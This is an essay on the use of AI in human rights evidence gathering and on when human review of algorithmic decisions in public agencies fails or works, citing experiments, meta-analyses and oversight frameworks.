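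An expert report on an undisputed news clip would waste time, and a trial may involve thousands of items. But the defence has fewer people to check those items, and convincing fakes are becoming easier to make. The Berkeley Protocol takes a middle course by letting investigators do much of the verification themselves, while saying they should get a forensic expert to identify a person from their face or walk. The false face recognition matches in police work are a good reason for that caution.

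The court also depends on the companies that help develop its software. Microsoft, Accenture and their joint venture Avanade helped develop OTPLink, according to Just Security's *Digital evidence collection at the Intl Criminal Court*. The United States has since imposed sanctions on the court, and *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) discusses the court's need to rely less on American technology. If a supplier stopped cooperating, the court could lose both the tool and the developers who can explain it to judges.

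### Fake videos and real ones

People can also use AI to fabricate evidence. Malachy Browne, who helped found the New York Times's visual investigations team, expects verifying video and audio to become "extremely challenging" (Reuters Institute, *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*). Law professor Yvonne McDermott Rees points out in *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026) that people manipulated evidence long before AI.

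Software that detects fakes can help, but it works best on clear, well-lit footage, and much human rights footage is shaky, dark and heavily compressed. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tests detectors on AI-generated video of real crises, which is closer to what investigators face. But 240 of its 675 source videos came from the US military's media service, whose footage probably looks cleaner than a witness's phone video. WITNESS (2025), a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, has proposed a benchmark, TRIED, that would test how well detectors perform in real conditions.

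Even a good detector of fake video can do harm if investigators treat its results as final. Suppose 20 of 1,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real videos. It would flag 18 fakes and 49 real videos. If investigators discarded all 67, they would lose genuine evidence and help governments that dismiss real footage as AI-generated.

Flagged videos therefore need the same checks as any others. Some of those checks are weaker than they used to be, because if someone makes a fake from real footage of a real street, the buildings will match the satellite image and the shadows may be right. It then matters more who filmed the video, who first posted it, and whether anyone else recorded the event from another angle. Emily Tripp of Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations,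 if we can’t trust our eyes* that investigators may need to be "a little bit more imaginative".

### Victims who leave no footage

Some abuses rarely appear online. The Berkeley Protocol warns that women, minorities, poorer people and people in rural areas may have less access to phones and the internet. A woman who shares a phone with male relatives may not use it to report sexual violence, which also tends to happen out of sight. AI that searches only online material can't fill these gaps, and the large amount it finds may make the record look more complete than it is.

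Survivors and perpetrators may also use coded words that neither software nor an outside investigator recognises. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a free tool that gives investigators several verification models in one place. Its interface comes in Arabic, Japanese and eight official languages of the European Union, so an investigator who reads only Burmese or Amharic can't easily use it. Just Security notes that victims may struggle with the ICC's OTPLink because of illiteracy, language or a lack of internet access, or may not trust it with their evidence.

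People must check who is missing from the evidence before they draw conclusions from it. If an archive has 500 videos of airstrikes and three of sexual violence, the difference may reflect what people can film rather than how often each occurs. Interviews can fill some of the gap if the organisation has not cut interviewers to pay for software.

### Protecting witnesses and reviewers

Verifying a video can endanger the person who made it. If an investigator works out that someone filmed an attack from a third-floor balcony, she has shown where the attack took place and who probably filmed it. Publishing the exact viewpoint may lead the attackers to that person. The Berkeley Protocol tells investigators to leave out or redact details that could put sources and witnesses at risk.

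AI increases this danger because it can combine details quickly. Two anonymous statements may each be safe to publish, but together they might identify the only nurse who worked at a clinic on a certain day. Someone who knows the local situation should check a report for such clues before it is published. The Protocol also warns that technology companies may give in to government pressure for access to private information, so uploading testimony to a commercial service is itself a risk.

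Reviewers also need protection, because people who watch a lot of violence on a screen can develop secondary trauma even if they have never been near the conflict. Nesta gives this risk as a reason to automate, along with time and cost. The Protocol treats it as an ethical issue, and also as one of quality and security because people under stress make mistakes. It recommends working in pairs, taking breaks, muting the first viewing, using a small screen, and covering the graphic part of an image while studying the background.

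In the invented archive, the strict setting reduces the number of videos to watch by 99%, which must spare people a lot of distress. But each hour of viewing may be no easier, because a filter that looks for bodies or wounds removes the dull footage that used to give reviewers a rest. Software could help more by blurring the violence and showing only the skyline when a reviewer needs to establish the location. Managers would still have to limit how long anyone spends on the material, and avoid using the time saved to assign more of it.

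### How far to automate

The strongest argument for more automation is that most of the evidence would otherwise go unseen. Careful standards don't help a mother who uploaded a video of the strike that killed her son if nobody opens the file. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI can help search scattered archives, find patterns and relieve people of some of the emotionally exhausting analysis. Speed also matters, because a warning that villages are burning is more useful the next day than a year later.

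AI could also take on more of the verification. Working out where a video was filmed can take a person days, but if an AI system suggests a location, an investigator could compare the buildings there with those in the video in a few minutes. Automation is safest for questions like this, where an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm.

Critics reply that one false accusation can destroy trust in many true ones. If an organisation wrongly names an army unit as responsible for a massacre, the army's government will cite the mistake whenever the organisation publishes anything else. The accused may face sanctions or revenge, and witnesses may stop talking to investigators. A large archive makes a false accusation more likely. If an organisation published 500 findings without human checks and 99% were right, it would still make about five false accusations.

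The benefits to victims are also less certain than the benefits to investigators. In *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI*, Bouchebel (2026) concludes that AI still provides fewer results and less support for victims than it raises questions in transitional justice, the field that deals with the aftermath of mass abuses.

How much people check should depend on what the organisation will do with the result. An analyst deciding where to buy a sharper satellite image can act on an unverified flag, because a mistake costs only the price of the image. An aid agency could send a cautious warning after one person has looked at the pictures. A public accusation requires people to verify the source, place, time and cause, look for innocent explanations, and publish the method. Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) describes how the organisation used AI in its own work,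 which lets outsiders question the method as well as the finding.

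## Why do human checks fail, and what makes them work?

Human checks fail mainly because people are bad at telling which of a tool's outputs are wrong, and because agencies often give them too little time, information or incentive to find out. Checks tend to work better when the reviewer knows something important that the tool doesn't and has time to use it. Several other remedies are plausible, but there is little evidence on how they work in public agencies.

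### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and most of these concern American risk tools such as COMPAS and the Allegheny score. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input.

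Green argues that none of these policies offers reliable protection. An official who rubber-stamps every output can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions. Discretion helps only if officials override the right cases, and most of the studies Green cites found that they don't.

The policies on meaningful input don't define it precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that judges can already disagree with the tools, and that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. He adds that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

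Green also objects that these policies make bad tools look safe. If an agency doesn't trust a tool without frequent overrides, it should improve the tool or stop using it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they didn't determine the sentence. Green sees a contradiction here, because scores can't improve sentences without changing some of them. The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, because the court let scores influence other matters, such as what supervision an offender needs.

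### What the experiments found

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had people recruited online make predictions about defendants using a risk score. Participants were 36.4% more likely to go above the score for Black defendants than for white ones, and 21.5% less likely to go below it. Their overrides therefore made Black defendants look riskier, relative to white ones, than the score did.

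In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green concludes from this work and a companion paper, Green and Chen (2019), that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are typically wrong about when to depart from it.

A score may also change what people care about. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) examines whether people who see a risk score pay more attention to reducing risk, at the expense of other values. Green cites experiments on simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which this happened to lay people, law students and judges. A more accurate score wouldn't solve this problem. A judge who sees a high score might still, for instance, think less about the job a defendant would lose in jail.

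Officials might behave differently from people recruited online. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) cites Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding that people follow algorithmic advice more closely when it fits stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence. The full results of those Dutch experiments were more mixed. Participants in one study showed the pattern, but just as much when the advice came from a human expert. A later study of civil servants did not find it, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had recently made officials wary of bias. Selective adherence is therefore a risk, but not every group of officials shows it.

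The widest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23).

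The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better, adding AI raised performance above what either achieved alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
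| Classify photographs of birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so the finding applies directly to decision support.

### Do the findings hold for newer AI?

The performance figures from those experiments are out of date because the AI is old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that only the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss when people and AI worked together, compared with the better of the two working alone. That might have meant the problem was fading.

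This pattern does not seem to have faded. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), so the average person with AI did better than roughly 70% of people without it. But they still did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits of their work were small.

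The two reviews differ on whether explanations help. The earlier one found that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference, while the newer one found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis that could reconcile these findings. In that analysis, explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task and people had a reason to check. A link to the right page of a file might be easy enough to check, but a list of 100 statistical weights would not be.

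Wrong advice from an AI can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with an AI that the researchers had deliberately made imperfect.

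### Why a better tool is harder to check

Simple arithmetic explains why people often make a good tool's decisions worse. Suppose a tool decides whether each of 400 old convictions qualifies for clearance and gets 80 wrong, and a reviewer then checks all 400.

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 288 | 56 |
| Reviewer overrides | 32 | 24 |

The reviewer overrides 30% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones, so the reviewer has some skill. But the reviewer corrects 24 errors and introduces 32 new ones, so the total rises from 80 to 88.

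The review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. Rearranging this shows how selective the reviewer must be:

| Tool's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to override a wrong answer than a right one |
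|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

As a tool improves, a reviewer of unchanged skill will eventually start to do harm. If the reviewer also becomes less careful, as the recruiters did, this happens sooner. (The table counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they are not in child protection or bail.)

Public agencies' risk scores are well above the bottom of this table. COMPAS was right only about 65% of the time in one experiment, so a judge who was about twice as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one would reduce its errors. AI that compares documents or transcribes speech may be accurate enough that a reviewer should change its output only with clear evidence, such as a page that contradicts it.

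### Checks that worked in practice

The strongest evidence against Green's argument comes from real agencies. Green acknowledges one case, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny screeners overrode many faulty scores. More evidence has appeared since. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, child protection workers who had a score did at least as well as the score probably would have done alone. In Dane County, the judge required unnecessary bail less often than the tool would have. However, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges in another city predicted worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

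The Colorado teams had information that their tool ignored and time to discuss it, while the bail judges usually had little of either. The two settings also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that information and time made the difference. But it fits the laboratory finding that people add most when their judgment is better than the AI's.

Green's general claim about people's ability is therefore too strong. But the field trials don't refute the objection that human oversight can make an unacceptable tool look acceptable.

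### How workplaces weaken the check

Agencies often buy AI because they have too few staff, and the same shortage then limits the checking. If a tool produced 140 recommendations a day, one reviewer working seven hours would have three minutes for each. If a proper check took 15 minutes, the agency would need five reviewers, whose pay might cancel the savings. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban tell agencies to count this cost before they buy.

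Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues found that final accuracy barely fell when people had less time, but this may not hold for reading a family's file, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to compare two faces. Spatola adds that targets also matter. If managers reward speed and nobody rewards catching errors, an official can sensibly choose to accept the output, even if they know about automation bias.

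The risk of blame also encourages screeners to follow the tool. When a child is hurt, a screener who accepted a low score can point to the tool, but one who overrode a high score appears to have made a personal mistake. Allegheny County's early rule on supervisor approval added to this imbalance by making high scores harder to override than low ones.

Reviewers may also lack the facts they need. Allegheny's screeners didn't know which data went into a score, so when they found a father's old conviction, they couldn't tell whether the score already counted it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend giving staff the original information, the tool's interpretation of it, and the tool's known faults.

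People's skills can also fade. Spatola found that tools that give direct answers, rather than helping people think, were associated with growing reliance. When such a tool later made mistakes, people missed even obvious ones. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an older version of the problem in industrial automation in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, then gives the same staff the harder job of spotting the machine's mistakes.

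### Who takes the blame

M.C. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A human-in-the-loop rule can put an official in this position if it attaches their name to every decision but gives them no say over the tool, the caseload or the time allowed.

Green applies the idea to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The three companies that produced the face recognition system blamed how people had used it. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the department's leaders, not the detective, had chosen the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

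The detective deserved some of the blame for making serious mistakes, such as relying on a line-up instead of looking for other evidence. A reasonable test of blame is whether a competent person in the same job, with the same time and information, would have caught the error. A competent detective probably would have, but a caseworker with three minutes to read a 60-page file would probably miss an omission, and the manager who set the workload should answer for it.

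Nutt (2025), in a research plan for London's councils, notes that it may be unfair to make frontline staff liable for checking AI and asks who is liable if those staff fail. Removing all responsibility from them would create another problem, because people who had to answer to others showed less automation bias in research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Agencies could hold reviewers responsible for how they reached a decision, and managers for whether the job was possible.

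### Deciding before seeing the output

An agency can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the tool's. Green cites two sets of experiments in which this helped people use algorithmic advice. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite another, in which wrong advice had less influence on people who had already formed their own judgement.

The main drawback is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. People may also defend their first answer, as the Douglas County teams did when they looked for flaws only in scores they disagreed with. This remedy therefore suits a tool that gives a complete answer, such as a face match, better than one that helps people gather facts. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the child protection teams saw the score before they discussed the new allegation, and the score may have helped them by summarising the family's history.

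Recording the person's first judgement also lets the agency compare it with the tool's answer and the final decision in every case. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who knows the tool's answer is coming may not try as hard.

### Better information and more people

Reviewers can add most when they have information that the tool lacks. An agency could arrange this by having the tool summarise a defendant's record while a person asks about housing, treatment and money. In the 2026 review, people and AI did better together when they divided the task. This is only an association, and the 2024 review found just three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance.

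Interviews take time, and extra information can mislead. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the less skilled bail judges said they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the skilled judges did. An agency should find out which additional facts improve decisions before it tells staff to rely on them.

Deciding in a group can also help, but five people who discuss a report for 12 minutes use an hour of staff time. The Colorado results are encouraging, although the trial didn't compare teams with individuals using the same score, so it can't show how much the group contributed. Groups can share blind spots, as the Douglas County teams did. Having each member write down a decision before the discussion would take little time and make it harder for one confident person to sway the rest.

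### Reasons for agreeing

Some agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval only when staff override a tool. This makes agreement the easier option, and the agency doesn't learn why staff accepted the other outputs. An even-handed rule would require the same short explanation whether staff follow or override the tool, as the first draft of Virginia's law did.

Research on answering to others supports written reasons only indirectly, and Green lists them among the practices that still need evaluation. Writing reasons for 1,000 decisions at two minutes each would take over 33 hours, and tired staff would paste in stock phrases. An agency could instead require reasons in a random tenth of cases, selected only after the reviewer has decided. It could also ask the reviewer to name one fact from the file that the tool did not use, since a stock phrase is less likely to work as an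 answer.

### Planted errors and random audits

Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect a tool's failures after using it repeatedly. An agency can do this by planting errors in the work its reviewers check. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the agency can estimate a catch rate of 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. It can rarely estimate the rate this clearly from real errors, because nobody knows how many there were.

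Planted errors need to resemble real ones, unlike the obvious errors that some police report software inserts. Before a case goes further, somebody must remove every planted error the reviewer missed. Staff may feel tricked, so managers should announce the practice and use the results to improve the job before using them to punish anyone.

Planted errors test how well people check what they see. They don't show what the tool left out, so an agency also needs to audit cases at random. In the invented hotline from the first section, the tool left 750 reports unflagged, and 30 of them concerned children in danger. If a second screener read 100 of the 750 at random, the sample would include four of those 30 reports on average, and the chance of it including none would be below 2%.

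An audit of this size would require 100 extra readings and miss most of the 30, but it would show supervisors roughly how often the tool fails to flag a child in danger, provided the second screener could recognise the danger. The audit should start with the paperwork, because it would be hard to justify investigating a family only because a computer had picked it at random.

### The power to stop using the tool

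If reviewers correct the same mistake every week, someone with more authority should fix the tool. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of an AI system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could raise the estimate each time, but some would forget. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also say managers should investigate when the override rate suddenly drops.

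Sometimes the agency will need to switch the tool off. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff be able to move quickly to a process run only by people. That requires enough staff who can still do the work, and an agency that has cut half of its screeners can't rehire them quickly.

An agency can prepare by having staff handle a random share of cases without the tool. This keeps staff in practice and gives the agency a comparison group, but if the tool helps, people in those cases lose the benefit. The practice is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the tool works, and harder once a good trial has shown that it prevents injuries to children.

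### Counting right and wrong overrides

For tools whose answers someone can verify, such as the one that checks old convictions, an agency can count good and bad overrides directly:

1. Take every override from a given month, and a random sample of the cases in which the reviewer accepted the output.
2. Give the original files to auditors who don't know what the tool or the reviewer decided.
3. Have two auditors judge each case separately, and a third settle any disagreement.
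4. Sort the results into right and wrong overrides, and right and wrong acceptances.
5. Scale up the sampled acceptances to estimate the total.

In the earlier example, auditors would read all 56 overrides and find 24 right and 32 wrong. If they also read a quarter of the 344 acceptances, they would expect to find about 14 errors that the reviewer missed, which implies about 56 among all 344. An agency that audited only the overrides would not find any of these missed errors. If the auditors often disagree with each other, the task may have no clear right answer, and the agency should be cautious about calling an override wrong.

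This method doesn't work for a single risk score. A child with a 20% chance of serious harm probably won't suffer it, so a good outcome doesn't show that the screener was right to override the score. An agency needs a randomised trial instead, like those in Colorado and Dane County.

Such a trial would need about 6,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 18%. A large county might collect that many in a few years, but small ones would have to pool their data.

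### Making agencies prove that the check works

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", which would make agency leaders justify a tool before anyone uses it. The agency would first decide whether the tool is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, including police face recognition. For the rest, the tool's role should depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is for the task.

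| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mostly or only people, with the tool where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy tool | Mostly or only the tool | Mostly or only people, with the tool where research shows a benefit |

Clearing old convictions under a fixed rule belongs in the bottom left if the records are good, and sentencing with a secret formula belongs in the top right.

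An agency that wants people to work with the tool must show that they can do the oversight asked of them and that the tool improves their decisions. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on lay people, then testing the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring those officials once the tool is in use. None of the policies Green surveyed required testing people and the tool together before use.

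The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before using a surveillance technology, city departments there must report on it, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as they already do for new regulations.

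Many agencies could not evaluate AI tools alone. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes thousands of under-resourced police departments, courts and probation units that lack the expertise to evaluate AI rigorously. A state could run one evaluation for all its counties, but a tool that works with experienced screeners in one county may fail with new screeners in another.

Publishing information doesn't guarantee useful scrutiny either. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined a Dutch city's public register of algorithms and its entry on a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. In workshops and interviews, eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices helped identify hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including that people might be unable to contest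 a wrong decision. The study is small, but it suggests that reviewers need to question the staff who use a tool as well as read about it.

Waiting can also do harm. Green puts the burden of proof on the new tool, but the existing way of deciding may never have been tested. If a score reduces children's injuries, a two-year approval process leaves some children unprotected. Green replies that agencies can reject a tool and still pursue other reforms. That is true, but they would need evidence for those reforms too.

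### How other proposals compare

| Proposal | Must the agency show that the human check works? | Who approves the tool? | What must staff record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes, before use | The public or an elected body | Data on how staff use the tool, such as overrides |
| Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban | It should test and monitor the check | The agency, with formal powers for people who receive benefits | When, why and for whom staff change outputs |
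| Oregon | No | The form doesn't cover this | Who reviews what, with a log if appropriate |
| Council on Criminal Justice | It should run a pilot before full use | The agency's head, for riskier tools | Every override and the reason for it |

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote their proposals for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They accept much of Green's critique but still want a person involved in individual decisions. They also want people who receive benefits to be paid to take part from the planning stage onwards, because someone who receives another person's records will spot the mix-up sooner than staff would. If an agency can't check outputs in time, they suggest it consider presuming that applicants qualify. This would protect applicants from delay, but it would be costly for an agency with a large backlog.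 They admit that nobody yet knows what training reviewers need.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) takes a much lighter approach. An agency must document what people will review, who may do it and who gives final approval. An existing step, such as signing a document, is often enough, and checking a sample may be enough for repetitive work. Before releasing an output, the reviewer should be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Higher-risk uses need more detailed safeguards.

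This is sensible for an internal memo, where most mistakes don't justify a long audit, but it would be a poor model for decisions about children or defendants. The pledge might make a reviewer more careful, but it can't help them find a missing page. If the agency doesn't also give reviewers enough time, the pledge comes close to creating a moral crumple zone.

*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), from the American think tank the Council on Criminal Justice, is closer to Green's position. It defines meaningful human oversight as review with access to information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. Under its proposal, agencies would define the problem, classify the tool's risks and benefits, negotiate a contract, run a pilot and keep monitoring. Tools that affect arrest, bail or sentencing would also need independent validation, a community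 advisory committee and a full annual reassessment. The council also says agencies should be able to freeze a complex, high-risk tool if concerns arise.

The framework is voluntary, and the Council on Criminal Justice tells users to adapt it to their circumstances. In September the council published *Critical Case Studies* (2026), which applies the framework to AI police reports, public defenders' use of general AI tools and the classification of prisoners. The cases are hypothetical, so they show how an agency might reason but not whether following the framework leads to better decisions.

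The framework's most useful step is the pilot, which compares the AI system with current practice and ends in a formal decision on whether to proceed. Under the framework, agencies should also publish how often staff override the tool and why, but staff don't have to give reasons when they agree with it. An agency could fill that gap during the pilot by auditing a sample of accepted outputs as well as overrides. For tools whose answers can be checked, the same files would show how the tool would have performed alone, and so whether reviewers removed more errors than they added.
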